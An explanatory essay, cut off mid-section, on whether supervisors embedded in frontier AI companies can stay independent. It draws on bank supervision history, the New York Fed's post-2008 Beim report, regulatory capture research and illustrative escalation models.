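# Can supervisors placed inside frontier AI companies keep independent judgment?

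## What does it mean to place supervisors inside an AI company?

Frontier AI companies are the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI systems. Several lawmakers and researchers want people from outside these companies to work inside them for long periods, watch how they build and use their models, and warn someone with authority when something looks dangerous. Some would give the job to government staff, while others prefer third-party evaluators, non-government organisations that test AI models or examine their developers.

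An embedded supervisor is an outsider assigned to one company for a long time, with standing access to its staff, documents and systems. Bank regulators have used this arrangement for decades, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Doubts about the arrangement also come from banking. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reviewed its own work in 2009, after the financial crisis, it found examiners who had seen problems but not pressed them. The worry for AI is that supervisors who deal with a company's staff every day will lose their independent judgment. Independent judgment is the ability to reach and report the conclusion the evidence supports, even if it is unwelcome to the company or the supervisor's superiors, or could hurt the supervisor's career.

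### Supervision, rules, licences and audits

Supervision has a narrower meaning in regulation than in ordinary speech. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines it by two elements, access to information and discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level without first opening an investigation. A bank supervisor who dislikes a new product can then offer informal advice, require changes, delay the launch or begin formal enforcement. Without that discretion, a supervisor who read about a reckless plan would have to wait to act until it broke a specific rule.

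California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies instead on fixed rules. According to the think tank Brookings, a developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a frontier model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. An official who enforces a deadline has fairly little to judge, although someone still has to decide what counts as critical.

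A regulator grants or refuses a licence at one moment. For example, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an issue of the newsletter *Transformer*. In a periodic audit, an outsider examines the company against some standard, perhaps once a year, and then leaves. Licences and audits share a weakness. The company knows when the examination is coming and can change a good deal afterwards.

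Discretion lets supervisors adapt, but it also makes their failures hard to see. Outsiders can fairly easily establish afterwards that a company missed a fifteen-day deadline and the regulator did nothing. If a supervisor hears about a worrying plan and decides that an informal conversation is enough, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the supervisor was being patient or was deferring to the company's view without testing it. Wills lists deference as one drawback of his own proposal. He calls it a weak form of regulatory capture, which occurs when a regulator serves the firms it oversees at the public's expense, and he thinks the risk is greatest where those firms can pay much higher salaries than the government.

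In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer paper behind the essay, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could actually succeed. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first two concern AI and its dangers, but the third depends partly on how supervisors behave, and the best available evidence on that is the record of banking supervision.

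### What "embedded" can mean

People who talk about embedding supervisors usually mean that a regulator receives continuous information from a firm, assigns staff to work only on that firm, and places staff in the firm's building. A regulator can do any of these without the others.

Continuous information means a constant flow of reports, data and conversation instead of occasional inspections. Large US banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They also meet regularly with managers to learn what the reports leave out. Some information can be gathered without human contact. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices US brokers, runs algorithms over reports of securities trades to look for market manipulation. An AI regulator could take a similar feed from a company's internal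 monitoring systems, but the feed would include only what somebody had thought to standardise in advance, so it would probably miss the novel problems that worry people most about AI.

Dedicated staff spend their time on one company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. A team like that learns who really makes the decisions, how the firm's systems fit together, and which of its explanations have proved unreliable before. Its members also deal with the same people at the firm for years.

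Working on site is the most visible part of placing supervisors inside a company, and possibly the least important. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to station examiners permanently at the largest national banks it supervises. British regulators also supervise big banks continuously, but mostly without stationing staff there. Nuclear inspectors have a strong reason to be on site, since much of what can go wrong at a power plant is physical. At an AI company, most of the evidence is digital, so a supervisor could read it from anywhere. The main exception is close examination of an unreleased model's internals, because a copy held outside the company would give thieves a second target.

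These differences affect any attempt to protect a supervisor's judgment. Moving an examiner out of the building ends the shared lunches, but the examiner can still spend five years on daily calls with the same engineers.

### From noticing to action

A supervisor's concern does the public no good until somebody changes a decision because of it. Five things have to happen on the way:

1. The supervisor notices a problem.
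2. The supervisor judges it to be serious.
3. The supervisor reports it.
4. The supervisor's agency takes it up.
5. The company changes course.

A supervisor at an AI company might learn that engineers have given an unreleased model wider access to the company's research systems and switched off a monitor because it raised too many false alarms. To notice this, the supervisor has to be in the right meeting or read the right messages. The engineers, who know the system far better than the supervisor does, then give a reasonable explanation, and the supervisor has to decide whether it is good enough. Reporting means putting the doubt in writing for a superior who may find it unwelcome, think the evidence is thin, or want to save the agency's influence for another dispute. The company may also refuse to change anything, or may turn the monitor back on at a setting that catches nothing.

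*Escalation* means taking a concern to someone with the power to act on it, inside the supervisor's own agency or beyond. It can fail even when access is perfect. To illustrate how much that could matter with invented numbers, suppose each of the five links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. A real problem then leads to a changed decision about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If embedding the supervisor makes noticing certain, the figure rises to 41% (0.8⁴). But if closeness also makes the supervisor a little readier to accept explanations and a little slower to report, so that those two links each hold 70% of the time, the figure is 31% (0.7² × 0.8²), slightly lower than without embedding.

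In practice, the links affect one another. A supervisor who expects superiors to drop a concern may never raise it. Still, the arithmetic shows that the two sides of the argument are focusing on different links. Advocates of embedding mostly argue that it would help supervisors notice things, and they are very likely right. Doubts about independence are about the three middle links, which are judging a concern, reporting it and taking it up. A legislature can grant access and the power to make a company change course, but it has much less control over whether a supervisor decides that a plausible explanation is not good enough. It is also hard to study how often this goes wrong, because a concern that somebody talked themselves out of leaves little trace.

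### The case for continuous supervision

Advocates of placing supervisors inside AI companies most often cite speed. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe that the risks of frontier AI change quickly and that many safety practices are still new. A detailed rule, such as a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol, is easy to enforce but may soon be out of date, and it encourages box-ticking. They therefore recommend that legislators begin with broad principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and that regulators and third parties closely monitor how each developer complies. They tentatively suggest that some regulators might be "permanently located in the developers' offices". Broad principles need close oversight because someone must decide whether a given practice satisfies them, and the vaguer the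 law, the more that decision depends on the overseer's judgment.

Their advice rests on seven stated assumptions, and they accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions fail. Two of the assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, yet are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. Both can be true, since the second only compares two hard tasks. But together these assumptions imply that an early supervisor would spend much of the time assessing arguments made by people who know more, in a field that, by their own account, is far from having a rigorous science of evaluation. They recommend urgently building up regulators' own expertise and moving towards rules over time.

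A second argument for watching companies continuously is that serious risks can arise before a product exists. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that many of the gravest risks come from institutional decisions, such as how to set up a training run, and that a regulator who tests finished models will arrive too late. He gives the example of OpenAI, which revealed a week after new users had discovered what its GPT-6 Astra could do that it was already using a better model internally to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Anyone examining only released models would have missed the better one. Wills expects supervisors to learn about such unannounced capabilities and to see how companies use AI tools in their own work.

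The complexity of AI companies is another reason to place supervisors inside them. Each company has its own systems, habits and vocabulary, and a visitor with a checklist will not learn them in a week. A company that knows exactly which figures the regulator wants can also improve those figures without reducing the underlying risk, which is harder to do when a supervisor may ask for anything.

All of this is expensive, and practical only because there are so few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, five companies would need between 75 and 100 dedicated supervisors, the size of a small agency. It would be harder to hire that many people who can follow frontier research. Wills concedes that governments often will not match industry pay, and hopes that public service and real decision-making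 power will attract enough qualified people.

Wills also acknowledges that companies may not know in advance what will satisfy a supervisor, that officials may act arbitrarily or overzealously, that the supervisor's remit may gradually expand, and that hackers may target the secrets supervisors hold. He thinks careful design can contain these problems.

### Government staff or private evaluators?

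The most developed government version is the SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. Maloy said in the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),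 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight.

Testing models is a narrower job than the one Wills describes, because an evaluator can run tests on site without attending management meetings or asking why a team made a decision. How far the SAFE AI Act would create supervisors in the full sense therefore depends on what else the evaluators may look at and how long each stays with one company.

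Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, had already proposed a bank-style supervisor for frontier AI labs. They argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in May that banks are "too dynamic for one-time approval" and that the labs need the same kind of oversight. They pointed out that bank examiners often sit inside the institutions they oversee, and that banks tell supervisors things they could never safely publish. Fees from the industry could fund the new body. Its leaders would need Senate confirmation and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would be partly insulated from daily politics. In August Conti-Brown made the case again in a podcast, Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026), and added stress tests, in which regulators ask how a bank would fare in an imagined crisis.

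*Experts Everywhere*, a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, draws the opposite lesson from banking. It objects that regulators supervised Silvergate, Signature and First Republic and still missed an elementary danger, that the banks had borrowed short-term and lent long-term until the two were badly out of balance. The objection has force, since those banks did fail under supervision, but it assumes that the examiners never noticed the problem. Better training or better data could address that failure, but examiners who notice a problem and hold back need a different remedy.

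Leicht wants embedded evaluators too, but he would keep them out of government. A few people from an outside organisation would sit in OpenAI's internal chat channels and its cafeteria, look through logs and ask executives for interviews, and they could contact federal agencies directly. He argues that government currently lacks the expertise, and that departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, so expertise built up in one could go to waste if another wins. He also dislikes having officials inside private firms and sees a separate organisation as a less intrusive buffer. He adds that the evaluators already get on with the companies' safety teams, and he expects that a chat channel would go quiet if government agents joined it.

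Leicht recognises that the same familiarity that keeps people talking may also make evaluators less willing to be adversarial. He thinks the danger is greatest now, while companies can choose whether to let evaluators in, and that a government mandate would let evaluators risk more friction with companies. This is plausible as far as access is concerned, because an evaluator whom the company cannot remove has less to lose by objecting. But the argument does not address friendship or shared outlook, and Leicht calls the social side of the problem open.

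In Leicht's design, a concern would also have to pass from one organisation to another before anyone could act on it, because the evaluators would have little authority of their own. They would inform and warn, and the government would make a separate decision each time, quite possibly through a phone call from the White House to a chief executive. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators and the power to block a release would both belong to the government, but a concern would still have to go through all the usual levels between a junior official and a cabinet secretary.

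Other groups put more weight on government capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued in August that no independent private market for checking AI companies exists yet, so government must do the job first and could hand over parts of it later. Leicht partly agrees about the market. He rates the evaluator METR highly but admits that the field is "not quite an ecosystem yet", and he does not want to rely on one organisation.

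### What exists in December 2026

No US statute yet requires a frontier AI company to accept an embedded supervisor. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it, Hashim and colleagues note, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. The delay fits poorly with the proposal's main justification, which is speed. The newest proposal, a California bill called the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 7 December 2026). The plans from Wills, Leicht, Schuett and colleagues, and the Wharton professors are still only proposals.

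Existing arrangements are looser. Developers work with the Commerce Department's centre on tests before release, according to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. Outside evaluators also examine some companies, on terms that Leicht described in September as purely voluntary. That month California's governor signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither measure puts anyone inside a company for the long term. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent testing of the most capable models, but the House version lacks it. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).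 A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

The federal government already uses a good deal of discretion. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn that practice into law. This discretion is close to one of Wills's two elements. The embedding proposals would add the other, which is standing access to what happens inside the companies.

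## How could working closely with a company weaken a supervisor's judgment?

A supervisor can go easy on a company while sincerely trying to serve the public, even without wanting money, a job, or a budget that depends on the company. Older theories of regulatory capture assume that officials act from this kind of material self-interest, but people who worry about embedded supervisors mostly do not expect them to take bribes. Several different pressures could make a well-meaning supervisor lenient, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Some of these pressures would act just as strongly on an inspector who had never set foot in the company.

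### Keeping the information flowing

Even a supervisor with a legal right to see everything relies on the company's staff to learn what is worth looking at. A log of several hundred experiments doesn't show which one worried the engineers, so someone has to mention it. Staff can stop helping in this way without breaking any rule. They can answer only the exact question asked, copy a lawyer into every reply, or settle the real issue the day before the meeting the supervisor attends.

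A supervisor who depends on a company's voluntary help has a reason to let small concerns pass to keep access for large ones. This is often sensible, but few concerns are obviously large at the start, and the supervisor will still need the company's goodwill next month. If this pressure is strong, supervisors are likely to raise concerns informally rather than in written findings, and to be most lenient on subjects where they rely most on voluntary help. They are likely to be bolder about anything they can read in an automatic data feed.

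A related problem is information asymmetry, where the company knows more about its own risks than the supervisor does and controls much of what the supervisor learns. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts this among the threats to bank regulators' independence. Its report *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) explains that regulators who depend on a firm for data and specialised knowledge may be unable to view that information sceptically. A supervisor who cannot check a company's explanation may accept it even when the supervisor has nothing to lose by offending the company.

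### Identity, status and relationships

In the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, US regulators generally adopted the positions that banks favoured. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that neither corruption nor honest debate fully explains this. He suggests that part of the explanation is cultural capture, in which an industry influences regulators through shared identity, status and relationships, without any material reward.

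Identity matters because people more readily believe members of their own group. Kwak cites experiments in which people who were divided into groups at random or on trivial grounds gave more money to their own group and punished its members less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army likewise trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and then named the bank regulator they worked for. This is only an anecdote, and the remark may have been a slip of the tongue, but a visiting inspector seems very unlikely to have made it.

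A supervisor who identifies with the company will probably be too trusting even of employees they have never met, and moving that supervisor to a similar company would not help much. At an AI company, the group that the supervisor and employees both identify with might well be people who take AI risk seriously. A supervisor recruited from safety research would share the safety team's training and worries. That supervisor might back the safety team against impatient managers, but might also stop checking a plan once the safety team had approved it.

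Supervisors may also defer to people because of their status. In one experiment that Kwak describes, the organisers named some players "stars", supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz but really more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s they also had the support of Nobel laureates. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of the banks' risk models had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and new methods that famous economists endorsed. If status causes deference, supervisors should defer most on the most technical questions and to the people they most admire. Some of that deference is reasonable, since the experts usually know more, but it is a mistake to defer to them on questions outside their expertise, such as how much risk the public should bear.

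Personal relationships can weaken a supervisor's judgment even without a shared identity or admiration, because people find it harder to harm the interests of someone they see regularly. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a friendly meeting at the US Treasury feeling more sympathy for the officials and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little". According to Kwak, the only material benefit on offer was cookies. A study of supermarket cashiers provides better evidence. A cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but only if their shifts overlapped enough for them to meet often. Embedded supervisors also work in view of people they see regularly.

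If close relationships weaken supervisors' judgment, supervisors should become more lenient the longer they oversee the same company, and newcomers who replace them should be less lenient. Working on site should not matter much. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, case managers for large banks are not always on site but could stay with the same bank for years. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports a warning from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that these managers risked developing close relationships with the bank's management.

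Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators and industry representatives are alike and have many social ties, where the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, and where the issues are technical and it is unclear who gains from each option. Frontier AI seems to meet nearly all of these conditions. But academic finance, conservative think tanks and the appointees of deregulating presidents also pushed for lighter regulation before the financial crisis, so Kwak concludes only that cultural capture probably contributed.

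### The hope of a later job

A supervisor who hopes to work for the company has a reason not to annoy it. If this motive dominates, leniency should be strongest among people with the most marketable skills, in the months before they leave, and towards companies that are hiring. But hoping for a job could also make supervisors tougher, because a company may prefer to hire an examiner who found what everyone else had missed. Only data on actual careers can show which effect is larger. The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, can also affect supervisors who never intend to leave, because some of the company staff they deal with are former colleagues.

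Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an auditor can collude with the manager being audited. In the model in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993), a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager will offer, which makes collusion costlier to prevent. This implies that the power to delay an important AI release would also make a friendly supervisor more valuable to the company. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, even when the sanctions for fraud are very stiff. Both models concern deliberate deals, so they apply better to job offers from the company than to friendships with its staff.

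### Superiors and outside critics

Superiors in the supervisor's own agency may also drop a concern or tone it down. GAO interviewed 109 examiners at the three federal banking regulators for *Bank Supervision* (2024). At the FDIC, examiners from two banks complained that managers had altered conclusions without consulting them or had been unreceptive to differing views. GAO did not choose a representative sample, so the interviews show that concerns get dropped or toned down, but not how often.

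Superiors may filter out junior staff's criticisms even when no one has grown close to the company. If so, junior staff's notes should be much sharper than the letters sent to the company, and the gap should be as wide for remote inspectors as for embedded ones. Filtering may become harder to recognise after a few years, because once junior staff stop writing down what their superiors will drop, their notes look as mild as those of someone the company has won over. The two explanations can also overlap, since the superior may be the one who has grown close to the company.

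Unclear procedures can have a similar effect even when no one wants to suppress anything, because a supervisor who doesn't know how much evidence is enough can keep waiting for more. Another GAO report, *Bank Supervision* (March 2024), found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for turning a lower-level concern into an enforcement action often weren't clear or specific, which may have delayed action.

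Fear of public criticism is another rival explanation, which Leaver (2007) models and tests in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*. In the model, a regulator must choose between a tough and a generous decision without knowing the company's true costs. The company knows them, and it complains publicly about decisions that are wrongly tough but not about those that are wrongly generous, so the people whose opinion the regulator cares about hear only about the harsh mistakes. This matters less to able regulators, who expect to be right, but it gives less able ones a reason to be generous so that their mistakes stay hidden. Too many decisions therefore favor the company, even though the regulator in the model is public-spirited and has no sympathy for it.

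Leaver tested whether bribes or concern for reputation better explained soft regulation by the US state commissions that set electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, a formal review can bring prices down, so a soft regulator will avoid starting one. If companies bribe regulators and find it cheaper to bribe those with long terms of office, longer terms should mean fewer reviews. If regulators are instead protecting their reputations, longer terms should mean more reviews, because regulators can worry less about their next job. The data fitted the second prediction. On average, a utility's chance of facing a review in a given year was about six percentage points higher under six-year terms than under five-year terms. An extra year also went with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household.

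This is good evidence against capture through bribes. It is weaker evidence about friendship or shared identity, since commissioners do not work inside utilities. Still, if familiarity alone made regulators soft, commissioners with longer terms should have been softer. The asymmetry in Leaver's model would probably also exist in AI. A company would complain loudly if a supervisor delayed a release for no good reason, but few people would hear about a reckless release that happened to cause no harm.

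### When does it pay to escalate?

A simple model can bring most of these pressures together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a supervisor has a concern and must decide whether to escalate it:

- *p* is the chance that the concern is real.
- *E* is the blame for a false alarm.
- *R* is the loss of cooperation and standing that follows from escalating, whether or not the concern is real.
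- *B* is the credit for being right.
- *L* is the penalty for a missed problem.
- *q* is the chance that someone traces a missed problem to the supervisor.

Escalating brings an expected payoff of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*E* − *R*. Staying silent brings −*pqL*. Escalating is therefore the better choice for the supervisor when

*p* > (*E* + *R*) / (*B* + *qL* + *E*).

With *B* = 2 and *L* = 20, the threshold moves as follows:

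| Situation | *E* | *R* | *q* | How likely the concern must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating costs no cooperation | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Escalating damages working relationships | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The same, and missed problems are rarely traced | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 100% |
| No cooperation lost, but superiors double the blame for false alarms | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 40% |

In the third case the supervisor reports only what is certain, and with AI, they may not be certain until after the harm has happened. A low *q* seems realistic for an AI supervisor. For example, harm might follow from a decision about a training run two years earlier, which a dozen people discussed and nobody recorded in full. A conscientious supervisor would feel responsible anyway, which has the same effect as raising *qL*. This is one reason the character of supervisors matters.

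The public would usually want a much lower threshold than any of these. If a missed disaster harms the public 100 times as much as a false alarm, a concern deserves action once it is about 1% likely to be real. The supervisor's threshold would then be about 24 percentage points too high even when escalating doesn't reduce cooperation, and damage to working relationships would roughly double that gap.

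Dependence on goodwill, friendship and the hope of a job all raise *R*. Harsh superiors and loud critics raise *E*. Shared identity and status mainly lower the supervisor's own estimate of *p*. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that a problem is real, but the supervisor trusts the engineers and puts it at 30%. If the threshold for reporting is 50%, the supervisor stays silent and feels no conflict. Better incentives could lower the threshold, but they cannot do much for someone who sincerely believes there is almost nothing to report.

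### Noticing more and escalating less

Closeness also helps supervisors find problems, so none of this settles whether embedding is a bad idea. Kwak notes that the close relationships that make cultural capture possible can also promote useful sharing of information. The important measure is the share of problems that a supervisor both notices and escalates. Accounting researchers think about auditors similarly. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng cite DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it.

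Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a distant inspector notices 30% of problems and escalates 80% of those, so 24% of all problems reach someone who can act. If an embedded supervisor notices 70% but escalates only 40% of those, 28% do. The embedded supervisor escalates more problems overall despite being half as willing to speak up, and would escalate fewer only if the 40% dropped below about 34%.

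The result depends heavily on how much an outside inspector misses. If outsiders could already see 80% of what mattered, embedding would add little, and a modest loss of candour could cancel the gain. Outsiders probably see much less than that with unannounced AI systems that companies use internally. This favours embedding even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about supervisors' willingness to speak up.

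But the calculation wrongly treats all problems as equal. A company is most likely to be angered by concerns that threaten an important release or challenge a senior person's judgment. *R* is highest for these, so a supervisor may escalate 40% of concerns overall but hardly any of the grave ones. A supervisor's silence can also reassure people in a way that an absent inspector's cannot, because the company can say that its supervisor knew about a plan and did not object.

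The two arrangements can be combined. Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but do not collude. They find that the best contract may include random external audits. If the embedded supervisor and the distant inspector in the example worked on the same company and caught problems independently, together they would expose about 45% of problems. In practice both would tend to catch the same obvious ones, so the true figure would be lower.

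### Telling capture from honest agreement

Critics of the idea of cultural capture object that anyone can read it into any lenient decision. A supervisor who spends a year inside an AI company and concludes that its precautions are adequate may have become too lenient through close contact, or may be right. Kwak acknowledges this difficulty in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), where he recalls that the hard part of writing his paper was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology, meaning regulators' own views about the world. A disaster also does not prove that the earlier leniency was unreasonable, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

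Some scholars apply a stricter test for regulatory capture, requiring evidence that the industry intended to influence the regulator and acted on that intention. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) notes this view and the danger of misdiagnosing capture, so it often uses the broader phrase "threats to independence". Misdiagnosis can lead to an ineffective remedy. For example, if examiners agree with a bank because everyone involved learned the same economics, sending in a new examiner with the same education will change very little.

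The objection is strong against any claim about a single decision, but looking at many decisions can help tell the explanations apart. One test would be to give the same files to a second reviewer who has had no contact with the company. If the two reach similar conclusions, honest agreement is the likelier explanation. If the outsider is regularly harsher, the insider either has become too lenient or knows something the files leave out. Later events should help show which, because if insiders were lenient due to what they knew, the companies they let off should turn out safer than the outsider predicted.

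Another test is what happens when the supervisor changes. If a new supervisor finds serious faults that have existed for years, the company's practices cannot explain why the previous supervisor did not report them. Comparing supervisors who have more and less contact with the company would also help. Mistakes that mostly favour the company do not prove that closeness caused them, because Leaver's model produces the same pattern without it.

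What people wrote at the time can be the most direct evidence of weakened judgment. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) discusses emails from the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) investigation of Goldman Sachs. One SEC lawyer, James Kidney, wanted to pursue senior executives and warned colleagues against adopting Wall Street's way of thinking. The head of the team on complex mortgage securities wrote of "good people who have done one bad thing", which Kwak reads as sympathy for a whole class of defendants. Kwak cannot say, however, whether the SEC would have won the broader case. The lawyers also did not work inside Goldman, so any sympathy did not come from embedding.

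Regulators do not always record how they reach their decisions. In 2019 GAO found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency did not require its bank examination teams to document the internal deliberations or conversations with banks that led to consequential decisions. The office also required the teams to delete drafts of key documents. Those drafts could show whether an examiner softened a criticism after seeing new evidence or after a telephone call from the bank. When the office assessed its own risk of capture, it looked only at the tone of its press coverage and how often examination staff rotated between banks. GAO made nine recommendations, and the office agreed with one.

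## What did the New York Fed learn about its own examiners after 2008?

Regulators seldom let outsiders read what their own staff think went wrong, but one such account from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, became public without the bank intending it. The New York Fed supervises many of the largest US banking companies on behalf of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington. In the spring of 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to work out why its supervisors had missed the dangers behind the financial crisis and what they should do differently. Beim wrote the report with Christopher McCurdy. They found that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, but more of their evidence concerned how much supervisors deferred to their own bosses.

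### How Beim and McCurdy worked

Dudley gave Beim unlimited access in exchange for secrecy, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. Eight senior New York Fed staff worked with him through the summer, and the team asked about two dozen people, most of them also senior, one open question. Because the question was open, nobody prompted these people to complain about deference. But when only a few of them raised a complaint, nobody knows how many of the others would have agreed.

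Beim had been a senior banker at Bankers Trust, which the New York Fed supervised, so he knew how examiners looked to a bank. In an earlier study for the New York Fed, in 1997, he had also recommended monitoring banks continuously instead of relying on a single examination at the end of the year. He therefore had some reason to blame the New York Fed's culture and not the kind of supervision he had recommended.

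The public has only drafts of the report, from August and September 2009. Beim left it as a draft partly for secrecy and partly because he thought Dudley might ask for changes. Dudley thanked him, but Beim told ProPublica that he never heard from Dudley about it again. The report became public in 2011, when the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis released hundreds of documents.

In the version that ProPublica quotes, the best-known sentence in Beim and McCurdy's report begins "A number of people believe that supervisors paid excessive deference to banks". When Beim quoted it to the Senate five years later, in *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), he left out the opening words. This omission turned some interviewees' opinion into a finding. The longer version is safer to rely on because Beim and McCurdy had interviews but no independent measure of how deferential anyone was.

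### Deference to banks

Before the crisis, supervisors relied heavily on banks' own risk controls and data as a matter of official policy. *Observations on the Role of Supervision in the Current Financial Crisis*, an internal New York Fed paper from July 2008, describes an approach that concentrated on each firm's financial condition and the quality of its risk management. The idea was that supervisors would not need to second-guess every loan or trade once they had confirmed that a bank could measure and limit its own risks.

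Relying on a bank's own controls can work if the controls are good and someone checks them, but it works badly when many banks make the same mistake, because each bank's controls may look normal beside the others'. An examiner who trusted a bank's risk models in 2006 was also following instructions, so that trust is weak evidence that the examiner had grown too close to the bank.

Beim and McCurdy's second finding fits the closeness explanation better. Supervisors avoided confrontation because they wanted banks to keep talking to them. Some interviewees thought this deference had made supervisors "less aggressive in finding issues" and less forceful in following up on them.

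One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. Senior officials asked him to take it out, but he refused. He told ProPublica that the officials gave no argument and were simply embarrassed.

It is hard to know what the remark shows. Three weeks is very little time to form personal relationships close enough to make an examiner reluctant to criticise a bank. The supervisor may have meant that colleagues were already too sympathetic to the bank and that newcomers quickly picked up their attitude. If so, replacing one examiner at a time would do little good, because each new arrival would join the same team. The remark is also only one person's description, and the officials' embarrassment doesn't show whether it was accurate.

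Beim told the Senate that he had found supervisors timid but had seen no evidence that they put banks' interests ahead of the public's.

### Deference to superiors

The interviewees had more to say about their own hierarchy. Managers made decisions by consensus, and a finding passed through several layers of review before it reached a bank. In the report's words, "Ideas get vetted to death." Examiners worried about making a mistake or contradicting someone above them, and interviewees very often mentioned a fear of speaking up. Beim and McCurdy compared the officers' deference to that of an army.

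Consensus can weaken a finding even when every reviewer acts reasonably. For example, an examiner might write that a bank cannot measure its exposure to falling house prices. One reviewer asks for more evidence, another thinks "cannot" is too strong, and a third wants to wait for the bank's new system. By the time everyone agrees, the letter to the bank may say only that it should continue improving its measurements, which gives its managers little reason to change course.

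These problems can arise even when examiners aren't close to the bank they supervise, so moving examiners between banks would not fix them. An examiner who is afraid of the boss will still be afraid after moving, and perhaps more afraid, because they have to learn a new bank from scratch.

But the two kinds of deference can overlap when the manager wants good relations with a bank. ProPublica's account of the report describes gatekeepers inside the New York Fed who used their authority to protect the banks they supervised. The interviews cannot show how much of the managers' caution came from wanting good relations with banks and how much from ordinary bureaucratic fear of error.

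Some people had noticed that risk was building up. Beim recalled "lengthy presentations" on the subject, but said that no meeting ended with anyone proposing immediate steps. The failure came after people had noticed the problem but before they got banks to change, so sending more examiners into the banks would not obviously have fixed it. It is unclear from Beim's recollection whether anyone knew what the steps should be. An examiner cannot work out what to demand of a particular bank from a general worry that lenders are taking too much risk. The New York Fed also organised its supervision around individual banks, so it could easily have left no one responsible for a risk common to all of them.

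### Relationship teams and risk teams

The New York Fed divided its supervisors into two groups to combine knowledge of each bank with technical knowledge. Relationship managers worked inside the banks, each following one closely. Risk specialists had expertise in a subject, such as credit or market risk, and often came in when a relationship manager wanted a detailed examination.
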